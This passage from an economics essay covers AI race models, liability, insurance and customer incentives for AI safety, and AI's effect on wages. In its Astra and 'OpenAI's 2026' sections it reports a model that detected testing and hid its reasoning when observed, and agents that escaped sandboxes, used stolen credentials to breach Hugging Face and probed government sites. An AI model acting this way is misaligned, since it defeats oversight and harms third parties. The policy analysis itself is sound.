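The model has a critical market size. Below it, a firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI. Above it, firms race so carelessly that the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, but they still race because the alternative is a rival getting there first, which brings danger and no prize. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that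 wins." This result goes further than the small example, where winning is always worth something to the winner.

The critical size also determines whether extra money makes the race safer. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above the critical size, more resources mean more danger. Which side the AI industry is on depends on how much the firms value winning and fear a disaster, and outsiders can only guess at either.

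The model could explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on going faster. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules because such rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Free-market economists usually suspect that a firm asking for regulation wants to keep rivals out. In this model, the two motives are hard to tell apart because having fewer rivals also makes the race safer.

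### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

In the small example, firms are more careful when they have more to lose. With five firms, raising *L* from *V* to 9*V* cuts the risk from 29 to 7 percent. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much bleaker result that the size of the disaster makes no difference.

Tan imagines two players, which he calls sovereign agents, each deciding whether to deploy an AGI before the other does. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the leader collects *V*, while the follower gets little or nothing. Otherwise both suffer a ruinous loss of *D*. The leader's expected payoff is therefore *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The loss term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, and the player prefers to lead whenever *V*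 is greater than *I*/*π*.

For example, let *I* be 10, *D* 100 and *π* 80 percent. A player deploys once AGI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region. If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from deploying.

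The result holds because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy immediately and no more safely than the first would have. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, and the fear of destruction holds it back. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion about the stage before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's result is best read as applying to a player who is sure that its rival will go ahead regardless. If that belief is wrong, acting on it can cause the disaster the player wanted to avoid.

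A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Tan calls the difference the saviour premium, equal to *D* multiplied by the gap between the two probabilities of success. Suppose a firm puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent. With *D* at 100, the premium is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the firm should deploy an AGI of any positive value. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, though they can't all run the safest lab. By the same formula, a firm that thinks its rival is *more* careful should hold back, but founders seldom describe their competitors as more careful.

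*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and continually choose how fast to develop capability, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. While the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, there is some chance at every moment of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

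Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two evenly matched firms can each increase their profits by 10 percent a year if they race, or by 5 percent if they go only as fast as safety work allows. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 5 percent a year, both firms are better off racing and have no reason to agree to slow down. If the risk is above 5 percent, both would do better at the slower pace. Whether they can keep to it also depends on how much one firm could gain by speeding up alone.

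Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace (slow down to let safety catch up), depending on what each expects the other to do. When the danger is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. So two selfish firms can restrain each other without a government, but only if the danger is large enough. They also need to start early, because even under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other but already far beyond what is safe keep racing.

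Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can work on a better model for months before its rival finds out, it can build a bigger lead by cheating. METR's finding about Anthropic's unreleased models suggests that this is a real problem. But in the older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' positions. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose their level of care only once, and a team that learns it is slightly behind may gamble to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so information lets them punish cheating. AI labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better.

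### How much of the danger comes from rivalry?

Gan's model, mentioned in the last section, quantifies the problem for the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with safety fixed at 5 percent. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

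Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. The percentages here refer to the hazard rate added up over the whole period, not to the probability of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three labs and maximised their joint profit, the required reduction would be 0.25 percent, which is the cost of waiting a month for the money. A racing lab demands 8.3 percent, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 points are the cost of waiting, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5 are the value of improving its odds against the other two.

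The next table gives the share of compute each lab devotes to capability research and the resulting chance of catastrophe. Each middle row shows the results with one of the two distortions removed.

| Situation | Share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
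| One rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

The race takes 18 months, while the same progress would take 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest for first place closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the top and bottom rows if labs still ignore two thirds of the danger, but only 39 percent if that distortion has already been removed. The average is 65 percent. The two distortions multiply each other because a lab that ignores so much of the danger has much less reason to hold back from trying to win.

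These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two terms leave unexplained. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails because no strength of contest makes the labs spend half their compute on research.

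The common rule isn't the best policy for society either. It is based only on the labs' profits and leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better AI and the people outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. Cutting research to 0.06 percent of compute nearly halts it. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only from 75 to 47 percent.

Gan's results on what happens when only one lab slows down are more useful, because they concern how labs respond to each other. If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors likewise find that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size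 of the prize, and rivals may even speed up if the prize is small.

Forcing every lab to spend more on safety also helps less than it should, because labs that feel safer put a larger share into research. When the safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, so the risk falls only to 54 percent. Sam Peltzman, a free-market economist at Chicago, argued similarly in 1975 that drivers take more risks in safer cars.

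Gan's analysis is favorable to open source, on the other hand. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases fall far short of this ideal, since labs publish late and keep their best ideas to themselves. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

### Free-market objections

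Cowen's main objection to doom arguments in 2023 was that they ignored what customers want. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection would favour selfish AIs over humans, and put the chance of doom above 80 percent. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that, at least at first, people will use and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want to hire ruthless assistants. He also suggested treating the AI like an employee, whose pay can depend on results. He asked for a model that included both points.

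To include the first in the small example, suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed multiplied by its safety, so that a completely reckless firm never wins. With *L* = *V*, the risk falls from 20 to 17 percent for two firms and from 29 to 22 percent for five. If safety counts ten times as much in the market (speed multiplied by safety to the tenth power), the risk is 6.7 percent with two firms and 7.4 percent with five, so competition still raises the risk, but only slightly.

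This argument has some merit. Part of the training that makes chatbots follow instructions grew out of safety research, and it made them much more useful. Customers also won't buy a coding agent that deletes their files. But they can reward only the safety they can see, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers. A user may be happy with an AI that helps them break into someone else's network, for example. Cowen's employment contract has a related limit, because it deters bad work only if the employer is still around to withhold the pay.

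Another objection is that the industry's resources aren't fixed. A new lab brings in new investors, so it needn't leave the others with less to spend on safety. This is a fair objection to the result on splitting the industry, which assumes that total resources stay constant. Gan instead gives every new lab its own compute, and the chance of catastrophe still rises, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. If the danger from each lab stays the same as labs are added, each may slow down somewhat, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

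A stronger version of the objection is that a new lab might produce safety research that other labs can use. Neither model includes this effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at a fixed rate whatever firms do, and in Gan's main model, an extra lab adds nothing to its rivals' knowledge of safety. With such spillovers, adding labs could make the race safer, but only if the benefit outweighed the risk from the extra speed. Nobody seems to have measured either.

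Finally, a firm with no competitors can be careless too. The Soviet state had no competitors in electricity generation when its reactor at Chernobyl exploded. A monopolist may be impatient, badly run or overconfident, and no competitor will point out its mistakes.

The lone firm in the small example takes no risk only because it is perfectly patient. To add impatience, let *x* also be a firm's yearly chance of finishing, and let money lose 5 percent of its value with each year of waiting. With *L* = *V*, a lone firm then accepts a 12 percent risk of disaster, and two equally impatient rivals accept 21 percent. Competition still adds risk, but nine percentage points instead of 20. Comparing today's AI industry with a perfectly patient monopolist therefore overstates how much of the danger comes from competition.

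### What the firms have put in writing

AI companies have said publicly that their caution depends on what their rivals do. Rodriguez (2026) explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's 2025 update to its safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

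Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's new rule closely resembles part of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, in which a firm pauses when it is far enough ahead. But their strategy also has tied firms pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe, while under Anthropic's rule they keep going. Since the lead among released models changes every few weeks, a company that pauses only when it has a significant lead might never have to pause.

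The threat in OpenAI's clause to match a rival's carelessness might discourage the rival from being careless, just as a threat to race can sustain pacing. This works only if the rival would suffer from OpenAI's response and each firm can see what the other is doing. Otherwise, the clause just permits OpenAI to be as careless as its least careful rival.

The documents are decent evidence that the companies feel competitive pressure, or at least that they consider it a respectable reason to give. A company that found its pledge burdensome for some other reason would also have an incentive to blame its rivals. The documents are weaker evidence about how much safety work the companies do. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman AI. That decision did change the company's conduct, but it came after both of the team's leaders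 had resigned, so competition isn't the only possible explanation.

OpenAI has also made an expensive decision in favor of safety. Rodriguez reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The pause fits theories in which firms have something to lose better than a simple theory in which every firm always goes as fast as it can. OpenAI might have lost a great deal if Astra had attacked somebody.

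But the pause ended before the testers were satisfied. Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez thinks competition explains this, since each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. That may well be right, though a company with no rivals could also have stopped waiting once its tests could no longer show whether the model was safe.

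## Can customers, courts and insurers make AI firms careful?

A free-market economist can accept that rivalry tempts AI firms to neglect safety without wanting a government agency to approve their models. She would first look for others who can make carelessness expensive, such as customers who can leave, victims who can sue, and insurers who can raise their prices or refuse cover. In the small race in the last section, firms took fewer risks when they had more to lose, so the effect of these pressures depends largely on how much they can make an AI company lose.

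### Customers

Businesses will pay extra for reliable AI, which gives a company a reason to protect its reputation for reliability. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how this incentive can keep a seller honest without the courts. Suppose customers' trust earns an AI company an extra $100 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that income is worth $2 billion today. The company could save $500 million by skimping on tests, but its customers would find out and leave, for a net loss of $1.5 billion. Now suppose new rivals give customers more alternatives but also push prices down until the extra income is only $20 million a year, worth $400 million. The company would then gain $100 million by skimping.

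*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the incentives for safety spending along a supply chain. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run their chatbots. A chatbot that gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra training that makes such mistakes rarer. The provider first decides how much to spend, then bargains over fees with each agency separately. The agencies add their own training and compete for travellers.

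Tsoy finds that the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of everyone in the chain. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from the others. This business stealing makes the agencies more careful, whereas it made the labs in the patent race too eager to enter. If doubling the training data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formula implies that five agencies selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for nearly twice the safety that would be best for them as a group. But competition also leaves each agency with fewer sales to protect, so on the same assumptions each of five agencies aims for about 20 percent less safety than each of two would.

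The provider, however, may spend too little on safety. Its work makes every agency safer, but it collects only part of the benefit in fees. Together, the agencies would pay more for this work, but no agency can bargain on behalf of the others. This is a standard collective-action problem, and a moderate legal minimum for the provider can fix it and raise the industry's total profit. In the model, no minimum standard lowers safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may lead the agencies to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market.

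None of this protects strangers. Suppose a safer coding agent costs a customer $100 more a year, saves him $30 in botched work, and saves other people $1,000 in break-ins and fraud. He buys the cheaper one, for the same reason the baker in the first section bakes too many batches. In Tsoy's model, agencies care about accidents only because they lose business or pay fines, and the model leaves out catastrophes. Some customers care about strangers. Others worry about being blamed for what their agent does, but that worry depends on how likely the victim is to win in court.

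### Courts

When courts make a firm pay for harming strangers, the firm has to count a cost it could otherwise ignore. Liability appeals to people who distrust regulators because it lets the firm, which knows its product best, decide how to make it safe. It also partly answers Korinek's objection that waiting for harm means acting too late, since a firm that expects lawsuits has a reason to be careful before it hurts anyone.

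Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. American courts mostly apply negligence to car accidents and strict liability to unusual dangers such as dynamite.

Both rules work less well when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, since nobody can collect the rest.

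Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a new model with a 1 percent chance of doing $50 trillion of damage. The company could cut that chance to 0.9 percent for $5 billion. That would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so it is clearly worth doing.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could pay in full | $500 billion | $455 billion | Takes the precaution |
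| Strict liability, with $1 trillion to lose | $10 billion | $14 billion | Skips it |
| Negligence, with $1 trillion to lose | $10 billion | $5 billion | Takes the precaution |

Under strict liability, the company saves only $1 billion in expected damages, or two cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. It would save the same amount if the possible harm were $500 trillion.

A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell shows, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely rather than only making it slightly less likely. But the court has to know what proper care is. The company also pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it will release the model for any profit above $5 billion, even though the expected harm is still $450 billion.

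The best-known proposals for AI nevertheless rely on strict liability, because nobody yet knows what proper care would be. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that negligence requires a company only to adopt established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards it for finding new ones. This is a good argument as long as the company can pay, but strict liability is not enough by itself for harms that would bankrupt the company.

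### Charging for near misses

Robin Hanson's solution is to charge heavily for smaller accidents that resemble the big one. In *Foom Liability*, he considers a scenario in which an AI that is improving itself suddenly becomes vastly more capable. Its values change without its owners noticing, and it kills everyone. So many specific things have to happen in the story that Hanson expects many near misses for every catastrophe, such as an AI that tries to escape and fails. He would make AI owners strictly liable for these accidents, with damages of

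(*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

*H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers for lawmakers to choose. *N* is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of them are that the AI was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, and stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

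If *M* and *H* are $10 million each and *F* is 3, an accident with none of these conditions costs the owner $20 million. With four conditions it costs $1.6 billion, and with all eight it costs $131 billion. Hanson wants a policy that does a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it isn't. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with him about nearly everything else on this subject, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

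Weil reaches a similar result through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers, and secretly tricks and pressures people into taking part. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, or $10 million in all. If the court finds that deploying this AI also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add the expected harm from that catastrophe, $2 billion, as punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

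An award of $2 billion is the right amount only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If one in a thousand does, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which the company in the table above couldn't pay either. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warning shots.

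Weil's proposal would also require changes to American law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them be many times larger than compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times larger. He thinks legislatures or state courts could change these rules. Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, but Weil replies that regulators have to make the same guess earlier and with less evidence.

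A harder limit is that no court can hold a lab liable for the pressure it puts on its rivals. Weil says it isn't plausible to hold Meta liable if it publishes a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, and OpenAI then hurries and causes an accident. Even very good liability law might therefore leave much of the pressure to race. In Gan's calibration, labs that take into account all the danger they add are still several times more likely to cause a catastrophe than labs bound by a single shared rule.

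### Insurers

Hanson and Weil would both require AI companies to carry liability insurance so that victims who win in court can be paid. A LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability* suggests making the most ambitious labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A lab could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or its investors put up the capital.

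The requirement is necessary because a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has little reason to insure against it. If Shavell's man with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70 percent of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. For the company facing a $50 trillion harm, the share would be 98 percent.

An insurer can also reward care if it can tell careful companies from careless ones and charges them accordingly. If a careless company has a 2 percent chance of a claim each year on a $1 billion policy, and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance, the insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year for the careless company and $5 million for the careful one. The careless company can then save $15 million a year by becoming careful. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge them the same, and buying insurance then makes a company less careful, because someone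 else pays for its accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, draws the same distinction for compulsory insurance.

An insurer of AI can find out whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and whether access controls keep an agent away from systems it shouldn't touch. Both questions appear in Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*. Insurers also simulate an AI's behaviour to estimate its errors, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. But GPT-6 Astra could often detect when someone was testing it, and insurers have no obvious way to solve a problem that the model's testers couldn't.

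David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, pointed out that if a company records a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer might use the record to deny cover to its directors. This pressure could make executives fix problems quickly, but it could also make them prefer that nobody write the problems down.

AI insurance policies are still very small compared with the risks. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's of London, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars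 of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

Insurers fear many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will see more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and a $1 billion bill in the other. The average annual loss is the same in both cases, but an insurer that sets its reserves for independent errors goes bankrupt when the shared model fails. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted in *The coverage gap*, said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but he worried about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

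Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies when the harm arises out of generative AI. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the insurer Berkley went further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone.

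It isn't clear how many companies have lost cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quoted a lawyer who had seen more insurers ask regulators for permission to use the exclusion forms but didn't yet know how widely they would use them. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately. By September, a headline read *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL (commercial general liability) policies* (Rosanes, 2026). In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally says that insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in, and that many companies have lost cover without noticing. Her company sells underwriters the evidence to price AI risk, so she has an interest in the problem. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objected to the exclusions and said it would advise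 clients to go elsewhere.

An insurance exclusion for AI gives a solvent business a good reason to choose its AI carefully, because the business has to pay for its own accidents. But most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, not to the labs that build it. A blanket exclusion also applies equally to careful and careless users, so nobody gets a discount for making AI safer.

### OpenAI's 2026

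In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and used stolen login credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced that it had contained the breach. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so the incident is a good case for examining how well pressure from customers, courts and insurers protects third parties.

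Insurance seems to make the wrong people pay for AI accidents. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's ordinary cyber policy may well pay for an attack by an autonomous agent, since such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The company that launched the agent wouldn't automatically be insured for its own liability. Unless the victim or its insurer recovers the money from the AI company, potential victims pay for that company's accidents through their premiums.

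A court might find that the case met three of the conditions in Hanson's formula: the AI was an agent, it stole, and it reportedly tried to conceal what it was doing. With the invented numbers above, OpenAI would then owe $540 million. If the court also found that the agents had a wide range of tasks and that OpenAI had monitored them negligently, the company would owe $4.9 billion.

If customers punished OpenAI, the effect should be visible in its revenue. The figures below are annualised, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve.

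| Date | OpenAI's annualised revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Report by The Information |
| End of February 2026 | Over $25 billion | Report by The Information |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Investor documents cited by the Financial Times |

The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026) relayed the first two figures, and Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) relayed the third. Revenue grew by about 8 percent a month early in the year and by an average of 10 percent a month from February to September, with no visible penalty.

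This is weak evidence, however. The latest figures come from unnamed sources and unpublished documents, and the September figure replaced an earlier report of about $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026), investors got the higher number by applying 70 percent growth to a starting point of $40 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) cites an unnamed insider who told CNBC that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships. If OpenAI grew by 70 percent to reach $50 billion, it started from about $29 billion. Either the growth began well before August or someone counted the $40 billion more generously, so the last two rows of the table may not be comparable.

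OpenAI might also have grown faster without the break-in. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, well ahead of OpenAI's. But Anthropic had already reported $47 billion in May, and Techzine's *ChatGPT still dominates, but Gemini and Claude are gaining ground* (2026) described ChatGPT losing ground in offices before the break-in. Customers were already moving to a rival, so the revenue totals don't show whether the break-in caused more of them to switch.

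Investors don't seem to have been put off much either. In October, OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, up from an earlier $852 billion, though it hadn't completed a sale at that price. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell when the lower revenue figure came out, but investors were reacting to OpenAI's sales rather than its safety.

Yet OpenAI did change its behaviour. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Ruiz's *Did OpenAI lose control?* reports that it paused training again in September, after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. It had already released GPT-6 Astra, but it shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed to meet its safety standards. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported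 that the company also told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Shelving a finished model is expensive and hard to reconcile with the idea that competitive pressure always overrides caution. But customers, courts or insurers weren't necessarily responsible. OpenAI may have feared lawsuits, regulators or its own models. A company can also act early to avoid a punishment, which then never appears in the data.

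OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public offers the clearest hint that outsiders mattered. Many people had expected a listing in the autumn, but Sam Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. A lawyer at Stewarts, quoted in World Journal's *AI失控執行長要負責 保險賠償風險增*, said OpenAI's shareholders could sue its directors over poor risk control if they could prove that it had cost the company money. A public listing would create many more shareholders with a reason to sue. But safety was also a convenient reason for OpenAI to wait, because it was earning $20 billion a year less than investors had been led to believe.

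## Will human work still earn a living?

Even if AI never caused an accident, it could leave people poor by doing their jobs better for less money. Economists who doubt this often cite comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in making a good when it gives up less of other goods to do so than its rivals would. A person can have one even if a machine is better at everything.

### Jobs that AI could do better

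Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gave the best-known version of this argument. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because an hour of typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

An AI company can run many copies of a model, so the model's time isn't limited the way a person's is. But every copy needs compute, and the supply of compute is limited at any moment. Smith imagines an amount of compute that can do $1,000 worth of doctoring in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor does $200 worth. If the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it on the patient gives up $1,000 of value. So it makes more sense for the human doctor to see the patient, even though the AI is five times better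 at it.

Smith adds that people might earn more than they do now because their customers would be richer. If average income reached $10 million a year, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

When Smith reposted the essay on Noahpinion in 2026, he explained that he had only called good jobs for everyone possible, though many readers took it as a promise. He said the outcome depends on some constraint that limits AI but not people, such as a shortage of compute or a legal limit on the land and energy that data centres can use. He now favours something like that legal limit.

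### What the wage can buy

A second example, with invented numbers, shows the possible gain from dividing work between people and machines. In an hour, a unit of compute with a robot attached can cook 20 meals or draft 100 contracts. A person can cook 4 meals or draft 2 contracts. Each meal the machine cooks means five fewer contracts, while each meal the person cooks means half a contract fewer, so the person has the comparative advantage in cooking. If the person spends an hour cooking four meals, this frees 0.2 hours of compute, which can draft 20 contracts. The person would have drafted two in that hour, so this division of labour produces 18 extra contracts.

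No employer will pay him more than the price of the 0.2 hours he saves. The table excludes the cost of ingredients and uses an assumed rent of $60 a day for his room.

| Price of an hour of compute | Most he can earn in an hour | Price of a meal | Work needed to pay a day's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $50 | 18 minutes |
| $100 | $20 | $5 | 3 hours |
| $10 | $2 | $0.50 | 30 hours |

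Trade produces the 18 extra contracts in every row, but a guaranteed gain from exchange doesn't guarantee a living wage. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise argues that comparative advantage implies some human work stays valuable, but that it can't be used to predict the wage, the number of jobs, or how people will divide the gains.

An hour of the cook's work also buys four meals in every row. Cheaper compute lowers his pay, but it lowers the price of everything compute makes by the same proportion. He can afford less only of the things that compute can't make cheaper, such as land. Whether he can live on his wage therefore depends on how much of his budget goes to those things and whether AI's owners are bidding for them too.

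Smith worries most about energy, which both people and data centres need. AI's owners could bid up energy prices until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or even food. He thinks governments would step in first. They may not need to, he argues, because other bottlenecks limit the supply of compute. As evidence he cites Rock's Law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But more expensive factories also make more powerful chips, and the cost of a calculation fell for decades while factory costs rose.

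### Copies and horses

The secretary keeps his job because nobody can make a second venture capitalist. Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that Smith's model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong. The important assumption seems to be that the number of producers is fixed. Raising and training another worker takes about 20 years, while a company with spare chips can start another copy of an AI in minutes. As long as an hour of compute earns more than it costs to supply, investors have a reason to build more data centres, and competition pushes the price of compute down toward that cost.

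A reader of Noahpinion compared AI to a music file, whose owner never has to choose between rich and poor listeners. Smith answers such objections by arguing that the opportunity cost of compute keeps rising because a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for it. Another reader pointed out that the billionth AI trading stocks earns much less than the first. As the best uses fill up, owners move on to the next best, and eventually to medicine.

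That reader has the stronger argument. Smith is right that no amount of compute eliminates comparative advantage, but the doctor's wage depends on the value of one more hour of compute, not the value of all compute. The two can move in opposite directions. Water, for example, is worth more to people than almost anything else they buy, but a glass of it costs almost nothing because water is so plentiful.

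The usual warning for human workers is what happened to horses. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920, but only about 3 million farm horses and mules by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the feed, stabling and human attention they needed. Human wages can likewise fall below the cost of living. But people, unlike horses, can own property and vote, so a low wage needn't mean starvation.

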